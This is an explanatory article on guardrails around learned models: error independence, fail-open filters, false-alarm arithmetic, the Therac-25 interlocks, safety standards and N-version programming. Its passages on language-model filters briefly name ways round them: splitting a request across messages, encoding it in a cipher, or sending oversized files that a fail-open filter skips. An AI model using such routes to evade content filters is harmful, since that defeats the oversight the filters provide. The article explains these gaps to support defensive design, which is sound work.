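# Guardrails around learned models: interlocks, value limits, word lists and classifiers as safety layers

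## What a guardrail is and how its errors are counted

In machine learning, a guardrail is a safeguard outside a learned model that checks, limits, replaces or stops the model's output before it takes effect. Examples include a filter that blocks abusive chatbot replies and a pressure sensor that keeps a train door from closing on a passenger the camera system has missed. A guardrail can be as simple as a list of swear words or as elaborate as a second language model that screens the first one's answers.

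A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. To build one that finds people in photographs, engineers collect many photographs, mark the people in them, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output mostly matches the marks, without anyone writing down what a person looks like. Language models are built in a similar way from text. Learned models can work very well, but engineers can't tell from the code what a model will do with a photograph unlike the ones in the collection.

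### Why the mistakes are not random

*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), contrasts the failures of models with those of physical parts. Steel axles break largely independently of one another, so an engineer can estimate each one's probability of breaking and work out how much a spare would help. Software fails on the specific inputs that trigger a bug, and every copy fails on the same inputs. Models resemble software in this respect. Most give the same output each time for the same input, so if one misclassifies a photograph, it will do so every time.

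Kästner gives the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users, so its average accuracy doesn't measure the risk to them. Consistent errors like this can arise when a model learns a shortcut, such as labelling a dog as a wolf because there is snow behind it, or when its training photographs show adults but no children. An attacker can also look for such errors. For example, a sticker on the platform that the model always mistakes for an obstacle would hold up the train for as long as it stayed there.

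Real detectors show the same pattern, in a milder form. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight pedestrian detectors on images of 194,909 people in European cities. At one common setting, the detectors missed about 22% of people on average. They missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with legs apart or knees bent, and people in side view 6.3 points more often than people facing away. The side views matter most for safety, since a person in profile is often crossing the road. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 points on average. The differences were in the same direction when the researchers left out the smaller, more distant figures.

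Rare cases in the training data surely explain some of these failures, but may not explain all of them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) cites skin-lesion classifiers that do worse on darker skin because the training set contained too little of it. Rarity explains the elbow result less well. People with straight elbows outnumbered people with bent ones by three to one in the street images, yet the detectors missed those with straight elbows more often. If the training images had a similar mix, rarity cannot be the reason, and a designer who looked for weak spots by counting examples would have checked bent elbows instead.

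Kästner advises treating the model as an unreliable component, one that may be wrong at any time for reasons the designer cannot foresee. Better training reduces the number of errors but does not make the remaining ones predictable. The designer's job is therefore to build a system that stays safe when the model is wrong, and guardrails are one of the main ways to do this.

### Two examples

Kästner uses two running examples. One is an email program that suggests short replies, as Gmail does. A wrong suggestion is usually harmless, but an offensive one is embarrassing, and worse if somebody sends it. The simplest guardrail drops any suggestion that contains a word from a banned list. A more sophisticated one uses a toxicity model, a second learned model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive.

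The other system is the train, where mistakes can kill people. A vision model monitors the doors, and pressure sensors in the doors keep them from trapping a passenger when the model fails. Platform screen doors, which open only when a train is in the station, keep people from falling on the track. Kästner also counts the fence along the line as a guardrail, since it reduces how many obstacles the detector has to find. This is a slightly loose use of the word, because the fence makes the detector's task easier without correcting its output, whereas the pressure sensors override the vision model when it is wrong.

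SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, defines guardrails more narrowly as "independent mechanisms, separate from the model itself". By this definition, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests does not give it a guardrail, because the refusal comes from the same model that might fail. An engineer can easily check that a mechanism is separate from the model by pointing to the two components, but the definition assumes that the mechanism is also independent, which is a much stronger property.

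### The choices in any guardrail

A designer has to settle what the guardrail inspects, what rule it applies, and what happens when the rule finds a problem.

A guardrail can inspect the model's input, its output, or the effect of that output on the world. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a commercial filter that does the first two, screening the user's prompt before the language model receives it and the response before the user does. What a guardrail inspects limits what it can catch. Model Armor treats each prompt and each response in isolation and does not decode encoded text, so it may miss a request that is spread over several harmless-looking messages or written in a cipher. In Kästner's example of the third kind, a learned model sets a train's speed, and a separate controller takes readings from a gyroscope and brakes if the train leans dangerously in a curve. The controller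 needs only a measurement of the lean and a limit, so it doesn't have to work out the right speed for the curve.

A guardrail's rule may be written or learned. A written rule, such as a banned word or a maximum speed, applies exactly as written and anyone can read it, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A learned rule is a classifier, a model that assigns each item to a category. It can recognise an insult that nobody listed, but because it is also a learned model, it has its own blind spots.

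When the guardrail fires, it can block the output. It can also clamp it, which means moving a number outside a permitted range to the nearest permitted value, so that a commanded speed of 95 on a stretch limited to 80 becomes 80. It can replace the output with an answer written in advance for that input, fall back to a simpler and safer component, or stop the whole system. It can also refer the decision to a person. For example, Kästner's train might call a remote operator when an obstacle has not moved away within twenty seconds. This is often the most cautious option, but people who receive too many such calls start to approve them without looking. Google's filter also has a mode that records what it would have blocked but lets it through, which Google recommends for trying out new settings.

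### When the guardrail itself breaks

Guardrails run on computers, so they can crash. A system is fail-closed if it blocks output when the guardrail stops working, and fail-open if it lets output through. Kästner's train door should be fail-closed in this sense, meaning that the door must not close if the software that reads the pressure sensor stops responding.

Commercial filters for language models, by contrast, often let text through when they fail. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request if the filter is unreachable or has an internal error, which can occasionally expose unscreened text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* page described similar behavior for its Azure OpenAI service in 2024. If the filter was down or too slow, the request went through unfiltered, with an error message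 that the customer's software could check for. Presumably this is because businesses dislike outages. Software that uses a filter can handle failures differently. According to LiteLLM's *Model Armor* documentation, LiteLLM, a program that relays requests to language models, blocks any attachment that Google's filter cannot scan by default, but customers can switch that off.

A fail-open rule may be reasonable for rare and random outages, but it is a bad choice where a user can cause the failure. LiteLLM's documentation gives the example of a file that exceeds the filter's size limit. Under a fail-open rule, anyone could avoid the scan just by sending a file over that limit.

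### Two kinds of error

A classifier usually gives each item a score, and the guardrail blocks the item if its score reaches a chosen threshold. A false positive is a harmless item that the guardrail blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

The trade-off between misses and false alarms can be steep. One general-purpose detector that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed 5.9% of pedestrians when every detection counted, whatever its score, and 62.0% when only detections scoring at least 0.75 counted. Google Cloud offers customers three sensitivity levels and warns that the most sensitive one may block a lot of harmless content.

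A guardrail can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or avoid all false positives by passing everything, as *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out. A claim that a filter "stops 99% of attacks" is therefore not very informative without its false positive rate. The false positive rate is a share of harmless items and the miss rate is a share of harmful ones, so engineers usually measure them on different material. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors for Google's language models, presents false positive rates on ordinary traffic separately from miss rates on attacks.

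A guardrail's average error rate, like a model's, can be much lower than its error rate on particular kinds of input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the small ones could not distinguish difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry. The filters would have wrongly blocked a working chemist far more often than their overall error rate implied.

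Misses are harder to count than false positives because nobody complains about them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model used to judge automated agents that handle customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. At that rate, if it flags 10% of conversations as defective, the true figure is somewhere between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it raises false alarms. If it flags none, the true figure can't be estimated from its results. Only people checking a sample by hand can determine how many defects it missed.

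### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a very accurate guardrail raises mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a chatbot produces 10 million outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail flags 99% of the harmful outputs and 0.05% of the harmless ones. It then flags 99 harmful outputs and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Guardrail fires | Guardrail does not fire | Total |
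|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All outputs | about 5,100 | about 9,994,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of roughly 5,100 alarms, 99 are right, or about one in fifty. The number of harmful outputs and the catch rate are invented, but the false positive rate of 0.05% is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which is close to its false positive rate if nearly all traffic is harmless. The earlier system's rate was 0.38%, which would mean about 38,000 false alarms in the same example.

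The general rule is short. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of items that are harmful, s the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches, and q the share of harmless items that it flags. The share of alarms that are right, known as the precision, is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)q).

The key quantity is the ratio s/q, which measures how much likelier the guardrail is to fire on a harmful item than on a harmless one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, shows that at a base rate of 1% the ratio must be at least 99 for half the alarms to be right. In the chatbot example the base rate is one in 100,000, so the ratio would have to be 99,999, but it is 1,980. Catching the one harmful output the guardrail misses would add only one correct alarm to the 99, so nearly all the possible improvement would come from lowering q.

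A larger share of the same guardrail's alarms are right when the problem is more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That would be 5,000 in 10 million, and at the error rates above, about half the alarms would be right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes the same comparison for a defence against faked video and voice calls. When 1% of calls are attacks, 47.6% of the defence's alarms are right, and when 0.1% are, 8.3% are right.

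Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this base-rate argument in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting break-ins, and complains that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. The acceptable rate depends partly on what the alarm sets off. If the guardrail only withholds a reply, 5,000 people in 10 million outputs are slightly annoyed, and many companies would accept that. If it closes accounts or calls the police, the same error rate is indefensible. Cunningham and colleagues take advantage of this by having a first classifier that needs little computing pass suspicious exchanges to a better one, so that a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

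### The claim about independence

The example also depends on the assumption that the guardrail catches 99% of this particular chatbot's harmful outputs. A test on someone else's collection of harmful texts cannot establish that, because the outputs that get past the model's own training may be the ones the guardrail is likely to miss.

Kästner writes that when a second model guards the first, both can still be wrong at once, but if they are "largely independent and trained for different tasks" the risk is much lower than with the original model alone. That conditional claim is hard to dispute, but real pairs of models may not meet the condition. In the same chapter, he warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, and that even separately written programs often share bugs.

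The train door meets the condition fairly well. Poor light can blind the camera but doesn't affect a pressure sensor, so a passenger is trapped only if two unrelated faults occur or an operator has switched the safety systems off. The email program meets it less well. Suppose that one in a thousand of the reply model's suggestions is offensive, and that the toxicity model misses one offensive text in ten. If the errors are independent, one suggestion in ten thousand is offensive and gets through. Now suppose that all the offensive suggestions use recent slang that was scarce in both models' training text, and that the toxicity model misses this slang. It then stops none of the offensive suggestions, even though its miss rate on a general test is still one in ten.

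## Hardware interlocks and the Therac-25 accidents of 1985 to 1987

Guardrails are much older than learned models. An interlock is a device that physically prevents an action unless a measured condition holds. For example, an interlock keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. The pressure sensors in Kästner's train doors work similarly. Interlocks come closer to full independence than most guardrails because they usually share very little with the component they guard. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, is the best-documented case of what can happen without them. Its software was hand-written and contained no learned model, but it failed in the way Kästner describes, on particular inputs that nobody had thought to test.

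### How an interlock works

An interlock needs a sensor that measures something physical, a simple rule that compares the measurement with a limit, and an actuator that cuts the power or blocks the movement. In a thermal fuse, a small part in many hair dryers and coffee makers, a pellet that melts at a known temperature serves as both the sensor and the rule. The heating element's current flows through the fuse. If the thermostat sticks and the appliance overheats, the pellet melts, a spring pulls the contacts apart and the current stops. This happens regardless of why the appliance overheated or what any software in it is doing. The fuse works only once, which is inconvenient but means that somebody has to open the appliance before it can run again.

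Larger interlocks have separate parts, and designers usually arrange them so that losing power puts the machine in a safe state. For example, a spring may push a machine's main switch open while an electromagnet holds it closed, with the magnet's current running through a contact on every guard door. If someone opens a door, a wire breaks or the power supply fails, the magnet releases the switch and the machine stops. Some faults can still prevent this, such as a door contact that has welded shut, so maintenance staff have to test interlocks periodically.

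The machine also needs a safe state that it can reach by stopping. Turning off a radiation beam makes it safe, but an aircraft can't be made safe by shutting it down in flight. Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) describes NASA research flights in which neural networks helped to control a large transport aircraft and a modified F-15 fighter. Cutting the network's power during such a flight would be safe only if something else could fly the aircraft.

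### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours it used the electrons directly, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours it fired about 100 times as much current at a target, which turned the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their intensity. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger in such a machine is that it fires the high-current beam while the target and filter are out of the way.

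Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, compare the Therac-25 with an earlier model, the Therac-20, which also had electron and X-ray modes. The Therac-20's computer only added convenience to hardware that could run without it. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation in the rest of the machine. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for safety in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. Its 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL left programming errors out of the analysis, on the assumption that testing had reduced them.

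Eleven Therac-25 machines went into service, and six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
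| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Minor disability and scarring |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of complications in April |

The Tyler accidents came from a timing error. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and was back at the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. By then the program had looked up the beam settings for X-rays and started to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. A separate routine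 that positioned the turntable detected the change, so the turntable went to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Apparently nothing in the program compared the two.

The machine had an automatic shutoff, but it needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and the patient received the overdose in less than a second. The intense beam had overloaded the chambers that measured it, and overloaded chambers gave a low reading, so the display showed that he had received too little radiation. The operator also saw the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and an option to continue by pressing one key. She did, and the machine fired again. Such stoppages were routine, and a radiation therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

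After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault. It appeared only when they made the edit quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it at first. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, but that record was little evidence of what would happen when a practised operator corrected this one field.

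The Yakima accident of January 1987 had a different cause. The turntable had a third position, for lining up the patient, in which a mirror and a lamp showed where the beam would fall. While the machine was getting ready, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the full beam came on with the mirror still in its path. AECL fixed the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

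The skipped check was an interlock written in software, but it ran in the same program as the code it was meant to guard against, and a bug in that program disabled it.

### Faults that the Therac-20's interlocks had hidden

AECL's engineers had reused routines from the Therac-20 for the Therac-25's electron mode. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same fault in the centre's Therac-20. He had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped its breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started to use it, and then ran normally for months. The students made many unusual edits at the console. Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and that the same bug was the cause. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so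 nobody was hurt.

Accident research rarely offers a comparison this close to a controlled one, although the two machines differed in other ways. They shared a software fault that killed people on the machine that relied on software for protection but was only a nuisance on the machine with hardware interlocks. This is strong evidence that a simple, separate guardrail can contain errors its designers don't know about.

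The interlocks also hid the fault. Fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired its machine, but nobody linked this to the software until 1986. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not even know that the Therac-25 used some of the Therac-20's routines. Anyone who judged the software by the absence of injuries would have thought it dependable. The same mistake is easy to make with a learned model behind a good guardrail, because a clean record reflects the combined performance of the model and the guardrail. An engineer who wants to remove the guardrail needs to know how often it has fired, and why.

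### The repairs

AECL's first remedy was an April 1986 letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the letter as inadequate notice to customers because it did not describe the defect or the danger. Disabling the key could address only one bug, and the counter fault at Yakima was a different one. In February 1987 an FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find all the ways in which the software might fail.

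The final plan of July 1987 corrected the known bugs and put back independent hardware. A new circuit shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, without involving the software. Other changes kept the beam off when the turntable was in the alignment position or between positions, and ensured that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. A sensor showed operators the turntable's exact position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent check on the turntable in September 1985, before four of the six accidents.

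According to an FDA report, an AECL manager believed that the changes planned after Tyler, which the company had not yet installed, would also have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima. The changes together may have done so, but it is doubtful that the single-pulse circuit alone would have. The circuit relied on the chambers that measured the beam, and no such chamber was in the beam's path in the alignment position, because the designers expected no beam there. An interlock can cover faults that nobody has found, but only if its sensor is in a position to detect them when they occur. The FDA evidently wanted more than the planned changes, since it demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable a few weeks later.

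Companies have continued to remove working protection. Ladkin describes how an experimental Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors detected her, but its software kept reclassifying her in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking and relied on its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the car hit her. Volvo's system would have provided a second chance to save her, though it might not have succeeded.

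### Multiplying layers of protection

Engineers in chemical plants and refineries put numbers on safeguards of this kind through a method known as layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a hazard arises, and then multiply by the probability that each protective layer fails when called on:

accidents per year = hazards per year × p₁ × p₂ × ...

Suppose a reactor's cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm prompts an operator to act, and this layer fails 1 time in 10. An automatic shutdown backs it up and fails 1 time in 100. The expected accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years, which is a thousand times lower than it would be without these two fairly ordinary safeguards.

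The multiplication is correct only if the shutdown still fails 1 time in 100 when the alarm has already failed. If the alarm fails every time the shutdown does, the alarm adds no protection, and the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times higher. Real plants tend to fall between these two cases. If both layers read the same thermometer, and a bad thermometer causes half of the shutdown's failures, both layers fail together at least 1 time in 200. That alone gives 0.0005 accidents a year, five times the rate for independent layers.

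Such a calculation can also omit the most important source of failure. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault, and changed how the machine read its switches. It then claimed to have reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that the company multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks and ignored the software. The claim itself probably did some harm. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns three months after the change, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose, partly because they believed the machine had become much safer.

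### What an interlock can measure

An interlock can guard against a hazard that shows up in a physical quantity, such as pressure, temperature, speed, position or radiation, if a limit can separate safe values from dangerous ones. The Therac-25's single-pulse circuit met this condition because no legitimate treatment needed a pulse strong enough to trip it. The same circuit would presumably have let through a prescription ten times too large if the machine had delivered it in ordinary pulses. A dose of that size may be right for one patient and wrong for another, depending on information in their medical notes.

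The meaning of a sentence is even harder for a hardware interlock to check. A chatbot uses practically the same electricity whether it tells someone to take two tablets or twenty, and no gauge on the computer can distinguish the two answers. An interlock could switch the chatbot off, but a separate component would have to process the language to determine when.

Sometimes a designer can avoid this problem by limiting what the model's output can do instead of checking its words. If a language model operates a pill dispenser, the dispenser can have a drawer that holds only one day's supply and a timer that keeps the drawer locked until the next morning. This interlock limits the size of an overdose without any need to assess what the model wrote. It does not protect a person who follows the model's harmful advice with tablets from the kitchen cupboard.

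### Standards for AI components

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers protective functions like these, and its basic international standard is IEC 61508. Such standards largely predate machine learning, and some forbid AI outright. In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report covers the use of safety functions without AI to protect equipment that AI controls. It also favors a system that can tolerate a failure over one that relies only on a better model. The protection can be a conventionally built back-up controller or just switching off the power. The monitor that triggers it may use AI, but then the designers have to consider how independent the monitor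 is of the system it watches.

TR 5469 classifies an AI component by its use and by how well engineers can verify it. The uses range from level A1, where AI can make decisions inside the safety system, to level D, where it is outside the safety function and separated enough to have no effect on it. There are three classes of technology: existing standards suffice for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep-learning models usually belong to class II or III. The report gives no method for using class III at levels A to C, but at level D it allows any class, even a model that keeps learning in use. An interlock that is separate enough from a class III model can therefore make the model acceptable to use.

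Level D may be harder to reach than it looks. The report assigns a component to level C if it affects safety indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. Many learned controllers would do that. In the reactor example, a controller that lets the reactor overheat once a year instead of once in ten years raises the accident rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, even though the alarm and the shutdown work as before.

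Ladkin points out that the report contains guidance but no requirements, though courts may treat it as a statement of good practice. He mainly objects that it describes an AI system as a store of knowledge that a conventional program queries, whereas a neural network that steers an aircraft issues the commands itself. Safety functions for such a network must be placed between the network and the actuators. The objection seems fair as a criticism of the report's general description of AI, but less fair as a criticism of its advice on protection, which includes a conventional function that limits a controller's output at that point.

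According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), the car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, requires independent safety mechanisms that detect enough of the possible faults, and a monitor that runs alongside an AI component can serve as one. A newer ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers data, testing and the design of systems that control and mitigate failures.

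The successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry, its first part again covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still found only guidelines and the unfinished specification. For now, engineers can follow an established standard when they build an interlock around a learned controller, but they have only guidance for the controller itself.

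## Experiments on independently written programs, 1985 to 1996

An interlock has to measure something physical, and often there is nothing suitable to measure. A program that decides from radar echoes whether a missile is approaching, for example, produces only a calculation, and the natural way to check a calculation is to have someone else do it too. In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and L. Chen proposed a way to do this for software, called N-version or multi-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on every input, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

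Supporters of independently written programs hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that two versions would rarely fail on the same input. Avizienis argued in 1984 that this might also save money, because developers could skip some of the usual testing of each version and rely on the combination. Someone else suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

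By the mid-1980s engineers were using pairs of independently written programs in working systems. The Airbus A310 had two programs for the flaps and slats on its wings, and the system disconnected itself when their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways set signals around Gothenburg to red when two programs disagreed. The second program in each pair is a guardrail for the first, and a wrong answer gets through only if both fail on the same input.

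### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, who later investigated the Therac-25 accidents, doubted that the failures would be independent. They suspected that people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes at the same points even when they work alone. They tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by having 27 students write the same program, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California.

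The program was for an imaginary anti-missile system. It had to test radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. These tests were different for each program, so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

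Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided on about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written on one campus also shared faults with programs written on the other, so common teachers can't be the explanation.

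Knight and Leveson's tables show that the more accurate of two programs can be the worse guardrail for a third. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from California, was right on 99.9% of all inputs but failed on all 323 of those, so it could have corrected none of version 8's errors. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Version 22, the least reliable program in the experiment, failed about ten times as often as version 20 but gave the right answer on 287 of the 323.

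Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero at one of the points, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

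Programs could fail on the same inputs because of dissimilar faults, some of them in quite different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) developed a model to explain this, and concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent such shared failures.

### The objections and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One complaint was that students had written the programs casually as a class project, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that they would not build such software that way. But their average version failed on only 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any published from the UCLA experiments. The UCLA group had also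 used students, and the most experienced real-time programmer in Knight and Leveson's study wrote a version with several of the common faults.

The critics also pointed to a UCLA study with a stricter process and a larger program, which had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical, and that the UCLA study had not measured this. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ. Probably the best answer to the critics was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

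Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, raised another objection, which matters more for guardrails. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most of its versions make the same error, since otherwise the voter can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. This is true of an aircraft's flight controls but less true of a railway, where the signals can turn red and the trains can wait, so two programs that are wrong in different ways may still prevent an accident.

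On average, a vote among three of Knight and Leveson's versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, 15 to 20 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in their review *Modelling software design diversity* that, despite the average improvement, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

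Littlewood and colleagues also describe a 1985 experiment with professional programmers that used a fallback instead of a vote. In this arrangement, called a recovery block, one program runs first, a test checks its answer, and a second program takes over if the answer fails. It masked about 70% of the failures that the first program would have had alone. That is a useful reduction, but far smaller than one would expect from multiplying the programs' failure rates.

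Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI coding agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents worked in three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures but could be outvoted by any two good ones. Voting did not help when at least two of the three programs shared a mistake. For example, many agents computed the circle that passes through three points, but the specification asked about the smallest circle that contains them.

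### Why separate work does not give independent failures

A year before Knight and Leveson's paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that versions written by programmers who never met might still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

Of all the programs that teams might write for a given specification, let d(x) be the share that fail on the input x. Later authors call d(x) the difficulty of x. If we choose two of these programs at random, their failures on this one input are independent, so the chance that both fail is d(x)².

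Nobody knows which input will come next, however, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of d(x)² over all the inputs the system will receive. The average of a square is always equal to the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much a quantity varies. Let m be the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical single program, and let v be the variance of the difficulty. Then

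chance that both fail = m² + v.

An engineer who multiplies the two failure rates gets only m². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which rarely happens.

Suppose two layers of protection each fail on 1% of inputs. One input in a hundred is hard for both layers, and each layer fails on half of these hard inputs. The hard inputs then account for half of each layer's failures, so each layer fails on only about 0.5% of the other inputs.

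| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Each layer fails on | Both layers fail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Other | 99% | about 0.5% | about 0.0026% |
| All | 100% | 1% | about 0.25% |

Both layers fail together on about 0.25% of all inputs, or 1 in 400, whereas multiplying 1% by 1% would give 1 in 10,000. Nearly all the joint failures come from the hard inputs. The second layer misses only 1% of inputs overall, but it misses about a quarter of those the first layer missed, and this higher rate determines how much protection it adds.

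Even when programs rarely fail, differences in difficulty between inputs can increase the number of versions needed. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example in which the average program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000 and the vote must fail less than once in a billion. This takes five versions if failures are independent, but seventeen if there is a fairly mild spread of difficulty, in which no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. If most programmers get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

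The formula describes the average over all the pairs that teams might have written, and a particular pair can be much better or worse, as with version 8 and its two possible partners. Littlewood and colleagues explain that engineers also can't use the formula to predict the reliability of a new system, because measuring d(x) would take a large collection of independently written programs. An engineer can conclude from the formula that multiplying failure probabilities is too optimistic, but can't tell by how much.

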